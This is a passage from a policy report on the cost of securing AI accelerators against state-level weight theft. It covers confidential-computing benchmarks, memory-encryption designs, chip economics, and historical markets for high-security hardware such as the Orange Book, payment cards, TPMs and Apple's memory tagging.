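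The advertised figure is close to the best result. Across the 14 combinations, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 5% for short prompts and 3% for long ones. Only two combinations lost 2% or less. Nvidia also patched the serving software, SGLang, so a customer with the standard version could see a bigger loss. Nvidia's table omits the wait before the first token of an answer, although the company says it measured this.

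### Why small jobs and heavy traffic lose most

The main processor directs the GPU by launching kernels, small programs that each do one piece of a calculation. In confidential mode it sends every launch through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed a launch on a B200 at 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds are the same however much work the kernel does, so

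extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

This delay adds proportionally less time to a big kernel than to a small one. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model producing the next token for eight users, which takes about 181 launches. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as a single graph, which the GPU replays after one launch, it took only 4% longer than without confidential mode. The formula is a rough guide, predicting 2.2 milliseconds of extra time for 181 launches where they measured 3.7.

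Traffic between the main processor and the GPU slows for a different reason. Neither chip can read the other's protected memory, so data passes encrypted through a shared holding area. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports speeds on a B300 of 11 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 55 in normal mode.

The copies also have to queue. Serving programs normally copy new tokens back to the main processor while the GPU starts its next step, but in confidential mode each copy holds up the program and leaves the GPU idle. In one of Yin and Wang's runs, 1,138 small copies took 1.4 milliseconds each instead of 0.03, which accounted for nearly all the lost time.

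Work that stays on the GPU hardly slows. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an AI model's calculation, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The largest slowdowns come from moving a lot of data. Loading a model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds until Yin and Wang rewrote the loading software, which cut the time to 8.4 seconds.

### How much tuning recovers

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested an older H100 on Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, as a share of the slower, confidential speed. The losses are 15.0% and 17.5% as a share of normal speed, which is the basis for every result in the table.

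| Source | Hardware and software | Model | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, untuned | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B | 15.0%; 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s; eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5%; about 3% |
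| Yin and Wang | One B300, standard vLLM | Four models | 13% to 28% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM with one setting changed | Qwen3.6-27B | 9% |
| Nvidia | HGX B300 server, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Standard software loses much more speed than the hardware requires. Yin and Wang changed one setting in vLLM, another widely used serving program, so that it stopped trying to overlap its copies. They put the remaining loss at about 1% compared with a normal machine that also didn't overlap copies, and 9% compared with the fastest normal machine. Asad and Grunseid recovered nearly all the lost speed on a single GPU by moving the copying to a background thread.

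Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies work on confidential computing and gain if the technology looks fast. Yin and Wang's headline numbers are mostly from single runs, and Asad and Grunseid's single runs vary by about two percentage points. But both teams also published poor results for standard software, which do not help their employers. Wang and colleagues did no tuning and found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

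The performance loss also depends on the type of work. Asad and Grunseid measured a 14% loss of output on eight GPUs when the answers were 256 tokens long and about 1% when they were 2,048. The GPUs exchange most of their encrypted data while they read the prompt, so a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. In their tests, confidential mode used no extra electricity and took up 0.7 gigabytes of a B200's memory, out of more than 180.

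The performance loss from untuned software grows as GPUs get faster, because the encrypted channel does not speed up with them. The same software that lost about 10% on Nvidia's smaller RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on a B300. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to improve the channel even if no customer worries about state attackers. TDISP, the protocol AMD uses to admit a GPU to a protected virtual machine, could remove the shared holding area. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and drivers for it are not yet shipping on their system.

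### Training on many GPUs

GPUs that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, usually by passing data around a ring. With n GPUs, one exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps. At each step, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so it performs 4(n − 1) operations per exchange. A training step for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, involves 142 exchanges, so with four GPUs each GPU performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations.

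Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that this made training on four GPUs 8.7 times as slow on average, and 42 times as slow for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger packets reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to about three times. But Nvidia had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption with ordinary programs running on the GPUs.

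Asad and Grunseid later measured the real feature on eight B200s, where encryption is built into the NVLink connections. Two training jobs took 11% and 13% longer per step, and a third, which used lower-precision numbers to save time, took 24% longer. The two teams used different models and training methods, so comparing their figures does not isolate the benefit of built-in encryption. But the gap between 13% and several hundred percent is probably due mostly to the dedicated circuits, which a vendor cannot add to a finished chip.

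Encrypting NVLink reduces its bandwidth by 10% to 18% and makes small transfers take four times as long. Asad and Grunseid conclude that software cannot recover the lost training performance.

It is unknown how much confidential mode slows training across many servers. On this hardware, it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data straight into a GPU's memory. Data must instead travel through the main processors at both ends, over the slow encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, so the published figures don't cover the jobs that handle the most valuable weights.

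### Encrypting and checking the accelerator's own memory

These benchmarks probably don't include the slowdown from encrypting a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the data in that memory as encrypted. But Yin and Wang, relying on an outside analysis of Nvidia's design, say that the GPU blocks outside reads and leaves the contents unencrypted, as elsiejang1 also wrote of the H100. Matrix multiplication ran at near-normal speed, which fits Yin and Wang's account, though one memory-heavy test ran 9% slower.

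GPU memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot insert a circuit board underneath it, as researchers did with server memory. Lee and colleagues assume GPU memory is safe, but a state laboratory that opened the package might still reach it.

To detect altered or outdated data, the chip has to fetch check values and version numbers from memory along with the data. An 8-byte check value for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic by itself. Protecting the version numbers with a tree, like the one Intel built into its PC chips, adds more traffic.

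Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, simulated several designs on a model of Google's first TPU running 13 neural networks:

- A tree in the style of Intel's SGX added 30% to memory traffic and made the chip 22% slower.
- MGX, an earlier academic design without a tree, added 12.5% to traffic and made the chip 11% slower.
- With 512-byte blocks, which need fewer check values, the SGX-style design was 8.5% slower and MGX 4.3% slower.
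- SeDA, the team's own design, added 0.12% to traffic and made the chip less than 1% slower.

MGX and SeDA don't need the tree because AI programs use memory in a predictable order, so the chip can work out how many times it has written each block instead of storing and protecting a version number. SeDA also combines the check values for a whole layer of the network into one. Write counts are especially easy to track for weights, which don't change while a model answers requests. If the simulations are right, freshness would add far less overhead on an AI accelerator than on the servers where Intel gave it up.

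The simulated chip is a poor guide to the silicon a modern accelerator would need, because encryption circuits have to keep up with the memory. The simulated chip's memory delivers 20 gigabytes per second, while Yin and Wang measured about 3,150 on a B300. A circuit for AES, the standard cipher, that processed one 16-byte block per cycle at one billion cycles per second would handle 16 gigabytes per second, so a B300 would need nearly 200 of them.

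Xuan and colleagues use fewer circuits by deriving several masks, the random-looking numbers that hide the data, from a single AES calculation. In their simulation, which assumes an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process, area and power grow only slightly as bandwidth rises. They do not estimate what share of a modern accelerator the circuits would occupy.

This shortcut may also weaken the encryption. SeDA makes each mask by combining one shared number with values derived from a single key, so the difference between the masks at any two positions in a block is the same in every block. An attacker who knew the contents of one block could calculate those differences and use them to attack the rest of the memory. Xuan and colleagues regard the derived values as inherently secure. A cautious vendor could use ordinary encryption and still keep SeDA's savings in memory traffic, but this would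 take more chip area.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan et al., 2026) reports that a similar design is 12.3% faster and 87.6% more energy-efficient than earlier ones. Mostly the same researchers wrote both papers, and both rely on simulation, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Side channels

SeDA's threat model leaves out power and electromagnetic leaks, as Nvidia's does. Nvidia does defend against timing leaks by switching off the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools in confidential mode. Some AI software used those timers to choose the fastest kernel, so engineers had to switch it to another clock.

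Masking, a common defence against power and electromagnetic leaks, splits each secret number into two random parts and calculates with them separately. To multiply an input by a masked weight, the chip multiplies the input by each part and adds the results, so it does twice as many multiplications. This doubling is calculated rather than measured, and a working design would probably have more overhead.

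Doubling the work is practical in the root of trust, which handles a few keys. In the compute cores, it would roughly halve the chip's speed or require twice as many multipliers. Shielding the building and the racks, as the SL5 draft proposes, would not slow, enlarge or delay the chip, but it protects only developers whose machines are inside the shield.

### Why features have to be in the design early

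Chip architects decide which blocks a chip will contain and how they connect. Other engineers then write the detailed logic, check it and lay it out on silicon before tapeout. An encryption circuit between the processor and its memory delays every access, which affects how much temporary storage the chip needs and where its blocks go. Adding one late means redoing much of that work.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell buyers to approach vendors during the architecture phase, because "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, also warns of a "significant lead time" for both hardware and software changes. Neither team says how many months a feature takes.

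The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A chip feature requested at the end of 2026 would ship at the end of 2028 if it took two years. If it took three, it would ship at the end of 2029, after most of the target period.

Nvidia now plans a new generation or a major upgrade every year. Each design takes longer than a year, so teams work on several at once. A feature that isn't ready for one chip can go into the next about a year later, which makes it easier to drop a late feature than to delay the launch.

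A vendor can also ship the circuits first and finish the software later. This avoids much of the launch delay, but customers wait longer for the protection. Production-ready confidential computing on eight-GPU Blackwell servers was still new two years after Nvidia announced the chips. Yin and Wang could not run a protected eight-GPU job on their B300 because of a fault in the host's software. The approach does not work for tamper sensors in the package, which the factory has to install.

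Verification adds work beyond ordinary tests like checking that a multiplier gives the right answers. To test memory isolation, an engineer has to show that no sequence of commands lets the host read the protected area.

Each software change for B300 servers also has to be rechecked in eight configurations, because a server can give a customer one, two, four or eight GPUs and its processor may use Intel's or AMD's TEE. Yin and Wang found that customers still cannot verify the software that sets up the connections between their GPUs, because it runs on the host, which attestation does not cover.

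Mistakes in the silicon are the most expensive to correct because new firmware often cannot fix them. Vendors therefore have good reason to keep the hard-wired part of a security feature small and leave the rest to firmware. Tamper-protection technology may not be ready. O'Gara and colleagues list defences that can resist state-level attackers among the problems that need more research.

### What one percent of output is worth

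Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a feature that takes up 1% of the silicon leaves about 1% fewer chips to sell, which costs about $0.9 billion in sales a quarter. At a gross margin of 75%, at least $0.67 billion of that is profit. Even a feature that used 0.1% of the silicon would cost about $360 million in sales a year, more than the hypothetical $300 million engineering bill in the earlier example.

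A one-month delay would affect about $30 billion of Nvidia's sales. If customers can't buy elsewhere, most of those sales would be deferred rather than lost. Receiving about $22 billion of gross profit a month late would cost about $0.2 billion at an interest rate of 10% a year, assuming the factories can catch up. If production lines stood idle for a month and had no spare capacity later, Nvidia would lose much more, though less if the lines could make the older chip during the delay.

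The results change if demand limits sales, meaning that Nvidia could make more chips than it can sell.

| | Supply limits sales | Demand limits sales |
|---|---|---|
| Feature takes 1% of the silicon | About $0.9 billion of sales lost per quarter | No sales lost, at most about $0.2 billion of extra manufacturing cost per quarter |
| Launch slips by one month | About $30 billion of sales deferred, at a cost of about $0.2 billion if factories catch up | Some sales lost to rivals, about $3 billion if a tenth of buyers leave |

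During a chip shortage, silicon area is expensive but a short delay is bearable. Once the shortage ends, the extra area for added circuits would cost little, but a delay to add them could drive customers to AMD. If memory chips limit production, however, Nvidia may lose few sales by making its processor slightly larger, even while customers are queueing.

Under the vendor's decision rule, a feature that takes 1% of scarce silicon covers its cost if every buyer pays about 1% more. If only one buyer in ten wants it, those buyers have to pay about 10% more.

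Slower computing affects Nvidia less directly, because customers can leave confidential mode off and those who turn it on bear the loss. A customer that spends $13 billion a quarter on GPUs loses about $0.4 billion of computing at a 3% slowdown, and about $1.5 billion if training output falls by 12%. For a frontier lab, this loss matters far more than its share of the design cost, and it may be why a lab leaves link encryption off during training even when the hardware supports it.

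### Features that could arrive anyway

| Protection | Best available cost figure | Kind of evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and attestation | About 1% to 8% of inference output with tuned software | Measured | None, already on sale |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | 10% to 18% of link bandwidth, training steps 11% to 24% longer | Measured within one server | Speed in training, already on sale |
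| Encryption and integrity checks for accelerator memory | Less than 1% to 22% slower | Simulated on an old, small chip | Area, which nobody has measured on a modern accelerator |
| Checks on the order of operations | No figure | Research prototype | Verification and software work |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | No figure | None | Research, packaging and launch date |
| Masking of compute cores | At least twice the multiplications | Arithmetic | Speed and area |

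Checks on the order of operations may take less extra work than they seem to. Customers' engineers already record a whole step as one graph to make confidential mode faster, which brings them closer to the few large, verified programs that the SL5 draft suggests. Somebody would still have to verify the ordinary kernels in each graph, so this is only a start.

Memory protection is the most useful test of demand. Vendors could leave masking and tamper protection off commercial chips simply because these features cost too much or are not ready. If SeDA's savings hold up on a modern accelerator, cost would not explain why a vendor left out memory integrity and freshness, and weak demand would be the more likely reason. That conclusion could be wrong if the encryption circuits take up too much chip area, which Nvidia, AMD and Google could measure on their own designs.

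## Earlier markets for high-security hardware

Long before anyone made AI accelerators, other companies had to decide whether protection against strong attackers was worth its cost. Eight of their products are useful comparisons. Five facts about each one help to explain why it sold or failed:

- who lost out when the protection failed
- how few buyers made up the market
- whether a rule or certificate obliged anyone to buy it
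- how many units shared the fixed engineering cost
- which attacker the designers wanted to stop

Eight cases are too few to estimate the odds that Nvidia or AMD will build a state-grade chip. They are also well-known cases, so they miss security features that companies dropped early in planning and that left no record. But a single counterexample can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that companies never defend against states unless the law requires it.

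### The Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without security clearance used the same machine. A panel of experts estimated that not having them cost $100 million a year, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, already got secure equipment from industry by telling manufacturers exactly what encryption devices to build and vetting their staff. Stephen Walker, who led the Pentagon's work on computer security, hoped instead to persuade manufacturers to make strong protection "part of their normal product", on sale to anyone, while a government centre tested the results. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how his approach won, although the NSA insisted on hosting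 the centre. The programme therefore became a test of whether the commercial computer industry would build to a military standard.

The centre rated products against the Orange Book, a 1983 rulebook. A computer rated C2 had the access controls and activity logs that many commercial customers wanted. From B1 upwards, the machine had to enforce labels such as Secret and Top Secret, whatever its users preferred. A1, the highest rating, also required a formal proof that the system's design satisfied its security policy.

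The rulebook's developers expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move to higher ratings as demand grew, but most never did. Lipner's counts for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, 60 of which ended at C2 or B1. Only 15 products or versions reached B2 or higher, and four of those reached A1.

### The VAX kernel that Digital never sold

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, built a security kernel for its VAX computers, aimed at the A1 rating. The kernel was a core program that controlled every access to data. Its engineers, including Paul Karger, were confident that it would earn the rating, and outside customers tested it successfully. Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling any copies.

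Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there was "not a sufficient market" and that cancelling was better business than shipping a product that would lose money. He is not a neutral judge of his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. But Digital had already paid for most of the development when it cancelled, and a company that cancels at that point must expect sales too small to cover even the remaining costs.

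Some of those costs came from the product's weaknesses. The kernel ran on ageing VAX hardware that was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. It did not support Ethernet, the standard office network, and it was designed for many users sharing one computer when customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital planned to fix all this but was not convinced that sales would cover the cost.

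Export controls also shrank the market. Digital would have needed State Department approval to sell systems rated B3 or A1 abroad, and it expected the process to block many sales, including sales to close NATO allies. For AI chips, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes that the US government promise to exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, so that better security would help vendors sell abroad.

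Other companies fared little better than Digital. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to earn an A1 rating, but the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company settled for B3. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consulting firm that Walker had founded.

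### Why the buyers stayed away

The US government was the main customer for these systems and would have suffered most of the harm from a breach, so the gap between private and public loss does not explain the weak demand. Agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. One industry participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was "never really as large as people expected".

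A purchasing official could see that a secure computer was more expensive and older than competing models, while the harm from a leak was uncertain and might fall on another office. Low sales also raised the price of each unit, which put off more buyers.

Commercial customers had less reason than the military to buy high-security systems. Banks worried more about somebody altering their records than about somebody reading them, and most companies did not believe they faced the same attackers as the military. Hardly any companies sorted their staff and files into the clearance levels that higher-rated systems enforced. Even the military found those controls awkward. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email, a system that followed the Orange Book's underlying model was almost unusable.

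The VAX kernel is a weaker precedent for chips because customers who wanted its security had to accept a product that was slower, older and harder to work with. Nvidia can add protection to the accelerator its customers already want, and a tamper sensor inside a GPU would not change how they write or run programs.

The cost of the certificate rose too. By the mid-1980s, government evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, though the Orange Book required little of this at those levels. Vendors hired people to write documents that their engineers did not use. A chip company considering a voluntary SL5 certificate would also have to allow for the risk that requirements will grow, since the SL5 draft is still open to revision.

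### A purchasing rule that worked at a low level

A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, and an agency could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not passed one. The rule succeeded partly because it required so little that vendors could have their standard products evaluated without designing anything special.

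Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. He also doubts that the ratings achieved much, because when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products that had passed an evaluation proved no harder to attack than the rest.

The government paid for Blacker, a set of devices that protected the Defense Data Network, and Blacker earned the highest rating, A1, in 1991. Its developer was building for a military network, so it did not depend on commercial buyers as Digital did. This arrangement was close to the NSA's older method, which Walker had tried to replace.

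For AI chips, the most worrying part of this history is Lipner's conclusion that government "did not represent a sufficient market" to change how vendors built their products. Hyperscalers alone account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so an American agency would have little buying power if it asked Nvidia to redesign a GPU. But Digital had no private customers as large as today's hyperscalers, and none that would have kept its most valuable property in the machine's memory.

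### Payment cards, passports and key vaults

Banks and governments created a lasting market for tamper-resistant chips. The chip in a payment card holds a secret key that proves the card is genuine. Criminals can copy the card's magnetic stripe, but they cannot copy the key without attacking the chip.

In October 2015 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks deliberately changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops. If a criminal used a copied card, the loss now fell on the bank that issued the card or the shop that accepted it, whichever had failed to adopt chips. This gave shops and banks a financial reason to switch, though no federal law required it. Ross Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud in America and Europe showed how much depends on who pays for a failure.

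The networks also require chip makers to submit their products to specialist laboratories. Testers probe the circuits, measure power use to find keys, and try to cause errors with lasers or sudden voltage changes. Nvidia's threat model excludes these kinds of physical and side-channel attacks. Card chips resist these attacks at a low price because chip makers sell billions, and each chip has only a few secrets to protect and can work slowly.

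Governments are the only buyers of passport chips and also write the rules for passports. European Union law requires member states to put chips in their passports, and from 2006 the United States required newly issued passports to have a chip for visa-free travel. The companies that make bank-card chips could sell similar designs to governments, so the two markets shared much of the engineering cost.

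Hardware security modules come closer to what a frontier lab might want. They are sealed boxes or circuit cards that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. Some can detect when someone tries to open the casing, and erase the keys before the intruder reaches them. Banks use these modules to process PINs, and companies that issue security certificates to websites use them to protect signing keys.

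Several vendors sell hardware security modules, which protect cryptographic keys, even though the market is small and the modules cost thousands of dollars or more. Rules support much of the demand. Card networks and web browser makers require certified equipment, and US agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products validated under FIPS 140, a federal standard. At the highest FIPS level, a module must surround its keys with sensors that detect tampering. Banks would lose heavily if thieves stole their keys, so some would surely buy the modules without any rule, but nobody knows how many.

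A small market can therefore pay for tamper protection if each buyer has a great deal to lose or no choice but to buy it. The accelerator's root of trust is the part that most resembles these products. It stores a few keys, does little computation and gives off little heat, so a vendor could borrow well-tested techniques from card chips. The rest of the accelerator is much harder to protect, because terabytes of weights pass through compute cores that need powerful cooling and fast external connections.

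### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip for personal computers. It stores keys and records fingerprints of the software that loads at startup, much as an accelerator's root of trust does. An industry group wrote its specification, and manufacturers began putting it in business computers in the early 2000s, though few customers used it then.

In 2007 the US Defense Department told its offices to buy new computers with a TPM. That gave manufacturers who wanted military orders a reason to include it, but the department bought only a small share of the world's computers. Microsoft had much more influence. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially required TPM 2.0, so almost every manufacturer of Windows computers had to include it.

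Microsoft could set the rule because manufacturers needed its software, even though it is not a government and does not buy most of these machines. Nvidia has similar power over cloud companies that need its chips, and could require them to switch on a protection in every machine. No company has comparable power over Nvidia, although the largest hyperscalers come closest.

The TPM also became more useful once most computers had one. CNAS notes that many video games now use it to prevent cheating. Confidential computing could spread similarly if it came with every accelerator at no extra charge, because software companies would find uses for it that nobody had paid for in advance.

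Both rules required a TPM that met a standard, which is a much weaker requirement than resistance to a state. On some computers with a separate TPM, researchers have used cheap equipment to read disk-encryption keys from the wires between the TPM and the processor. A government could likewise require confidential computing on every AI chip, get full compliance, and still leave each chip vulnerable to someone with a probe.

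### Game consoles built to resist their owners

Console makers have defended their products against people with unlimited physical access and plenty of time, though no law required it. They often sell the machine for little profit and earn their money on games. A player who breaks the console's protection can run copied games, so the company that designed the security bears the loss directly. Intel had a similar motive for the strong memory protection in its early PC chips, which helped to stop owners copying films.

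In 2002 the engineer Andrew Huang recovered a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox by reading the data that passed between two of its chips. Microsoft responded in the Xbox 360, released in 2005, by putting secrets inside the main processor, encrypting memory and adding checks that could detect changes to the most sensitive part of that memory. Attackers got around these defences too by disturbing the processor with a precisely timed electrical pulse as it started.

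Companies will sometimes pay for physical protection without government intervention, as game console makers did. Their buyers did not want the protection, but it paid for itself because each maker sold tens of millions of consoles and kept the extra revenue from games.

However, a console only has to stop attackers much weaker than a state. If a typical player would copy ten games at $60 each, a method that costs $600 or more is not worth using. A laboratory that spends $1 million to break into one console does the maker little harm unless it finds a trick that others can repeat cheaply, whereas a state trying to steal model weights needs to succeed only once.

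AI developers who sell a model that runs on a customer's own machine must protect it from that customer, as console makers must protect their games. A console maker commissions the chip and bears the loss if its protection fails, so it does not have to persuade another company that the protection is worth building. But if a customer steals Gemini from an Nvidia server, Google loses the revenue. Nvidia designed the server's chips, so Google would have to persuade Nvidia to build the protection.

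### Apple's defence against state-linked spyware

The case that most supports the view that commercial demand will lead vendors to build high-security hardware is Memory Integrity Enforcement, a security feature Apple introduced in 2025 in the chips of all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air. Apple designed it to stop spyware that exploits memory errors, in which a faulty program reads or writes data outside the area it should use.

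The chip gives each protected piece of memory a secret tag. A program must present the matching tag to use that memory, and if the tag is wrong, the operating system can shut the program down. Arm, whose processor designs Apple builds on, published the idea in 2019, mainly as a way to find bugs. Apple judged that version too weak against a live attacker and worked with Arm on a stronger one, released in 2022.

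Apple is defending against attackers that are close to states. Its announcement, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, describes "mercenary spyware" as historically associated with governments and says its operators spend millions of dollars on attacks against a few chosen people. RAND assigns roughly that budget to an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, and a far larger one to a top-priority operation. Apple accepts that nearly all its customers will never face such an attack, and the announcement mentions no law or customer contract that required the work.

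Apple's work took five years and involved teams across the company. Apple says it gave security an "extraordinary amount" of its chips' resources, "more than ever before", in processor area, processor speed and memory for the tags. It reports "minimal performance impact" but does not give a percentage, the chip area used or the money spent. To save resources, Apple's engineers had software protect the larger blocks of memory and used tags only for the small ones that software could not protect by itself.

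The only dollar figure is a guess by an outside security research firm, Calif, which wrote that Apple had spent five years on the feature and "probably billions of dollars too". If it cost $2 billion, spread over 200 million phones, that would be $10 each. Nvidia makes far fewer chips but charges much more for them, and $2 billion is about 2% of its data-centre revenue in a single quarter. An accelerator designer could therefore afford a comparable effort.

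Apple's researchers tested the design by rebuilding six real spyware attacks, and could not make any of them work against it, even after substituting new flaws for the old ones. In May 2026 Calif's researchers reported getting past the feature on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026). One success does not make the feature useless, since Apple aimed to raise the cost of attacks, but that cost may be lower than Apple planned for an attacker with strong AI tools.

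Apple does not say what return it expected from spending so much to protect so few people. A likely reason for the spending is that Apple sells privacy and security to everyone who buys an iPhone, and reports of hacked journalists damage its reputation for both, even among people no spy agency would target. A small gain in sales or price across every phone could cover the cost. Apple also designs the chip, writes the operating system and sells the finished phone, so it did not have to bargain with other companies. The same integration is also behind Apple's unusually strong promises about its Private Cloud Compute service.

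Google offered a related protection on its Pixel phones a year earlier, but only to people who opted in to a programme for users at high risk. The two companies faced similar spyware but made different commercial choices. Apple considers Google's protection less effective, but this judgement needs some caution because the two products compete.

A frontier lab's reputation would also suffer after a theft, but the lab does not design the GPU. Google is the company most like Apple here because it designs its own TPUs. But Gemini users do not choose it for its chips, and most would never learn whether a TPU could resist a spy agency. Apple's feature also defends against malicious software by tagging memory, which is less effective against a technician with physical access to the chip. The feature is good evidence that a company will voluntarily defend against highly skilled attackers, but weak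 evidence that one will add tamper protection.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, an NSA-designed chip that encrypted telephone calls, but private buyers mostly did not want it. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key for every chip, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to the calls.

The Clipper scheme was voluntary, and businesses and privacy campaigners objected to it strongly. Customers who feared wiretaps could use free encryption software that gave no government a key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access, so the scheme did not work reliably for the government either. The government abandoned it within a few years. CNAS cites Clipper as a warning to policymakers who want security features in AI chips, and points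 to the security module in Apple's phones as a better model because it serves the customer.

Clipper failed because customers saw the government's key as a threat, whereas the VAX kernel failed because Digital's customers did not value its protection enough to pay for it. Clipper is therefore poor evidence about demand for features that keep everyone out, including the chip's maker and the maker's government. Foreign buyers could be similarly suspicious of an AI chip with strong tamper protection if they thought Washington could influence who held its keys.

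### How AI accelerators compare

The table applies the five questions to each product and to AI accelerators as they stand in late 2026.

| | Who lost when protection failed | Main buyers | Rule or certificate | Units sharing the cost | Intended attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX kernel and SCOMP | Government agencies | Government | A1 certificate, but agencies waived requirements | None for VAX, fewer than 30 for the original SCOMP | Spies using the same computer | Cancelled; commercial failure |
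| Payment cards | Banks and shops | Banks | Card networks' rules and tests | Billions | Counterfeiters | Lasting market |
| Passports | Governments | Governments | International standards and national laws | Hundreds of millions | Forgers | Lasting market |
| Hardware security modules | Banks and certificate issuers | Banks, agencies, certificate issuers | Card networks, browser makers, FIPS 140 | Few, at high prices | Thieves with access to the machine | Lasting market |
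| TPM | Computer owners | PC makers | Defense Department and Microsoft | Hundreds of millions | Malware and laptop thieves | Nearly universal, modest protection |
| Game consoles | Console makers | Households | None | Tens of millions per model | Owners who copy games | Repeated investment |
| Apple's memory protection | Targeted users, Apple's reputation | Households | None | Perhaps 200 million phones a year | State-linked spyware | On by default |
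| Clipper | Telephone users | Few private buyers | Voluntary government standard | Few | Eavesdroppers other than the government | Abandoned |
| AI accelerators | Developers, customers and the public | A few hyperscalers and server builders | No binding rule for physical protection | At least 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month | Mainly the cloud operator | Isolation but no promised tamper protection |

Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, so eight cases cannot show which factor mattered most. The successful products also differ from the failures in ways the questions don't cover, such as ease of use. The table can still rule out some simple explanations, such as that government buyers guarantee success or that a product cannot succeed without a rule.

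Strong protection came about in two ways. Apple and the console makers designed the security and suffered when it failed. In other markets, an organisation that others could not easily do without set the rules, as card networks did for banks and shops and governments did for passports.

Most of the loss from a theft would currently fall on Nvidia's customers rather than on Nvidia, and nobody yet plays the role that the card networks played in payment security. The frontier labs could try to play that role without waiting for a government, by refusing to place their best models on any cloud whose chips had not passed a physical attack test. Each lab would be reluctant to do this alone, because it would lose access to scarce computing power while its rivals kept theirs. Visa could move the cost of fraud to shops that delayed installing chip-card terminals, but a lab has no similar way to penalise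 a rival that keeps using weaker chips.

None of the eight products, including the successful ones, defended a large, hot and very fast processor against a state with physical access to it, so the first accelerator to do so would have no commercial precedent. Card chips and security modules resist serious laboratory attacks, but they protect a few keys in small, slow devices. Consoles protect a whole fast computer, but against people trying to play pirated games.

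## What government pressure on chip designers has achieved

Since 2025, members of the US Congress have pressed Nvidia to provide a way to check where exported AI chips are. Although they want to keep advanced chips out of China rather than to protect model weights, their campaign is the clearest recent test of whether a government can change what the dominant chip designer offers.

### From refusal to requirement

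The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. These were versions that Nvidia had deliberately made less powerful.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which covered high-performance chips for data centres. Exporters would have had 180 days to equip these chips with location verification. Only the bill's second stage came close to state-grade security. In that stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have studied stronger mechanisms, including anti-tamper features, and could have made them compulsory within two years.

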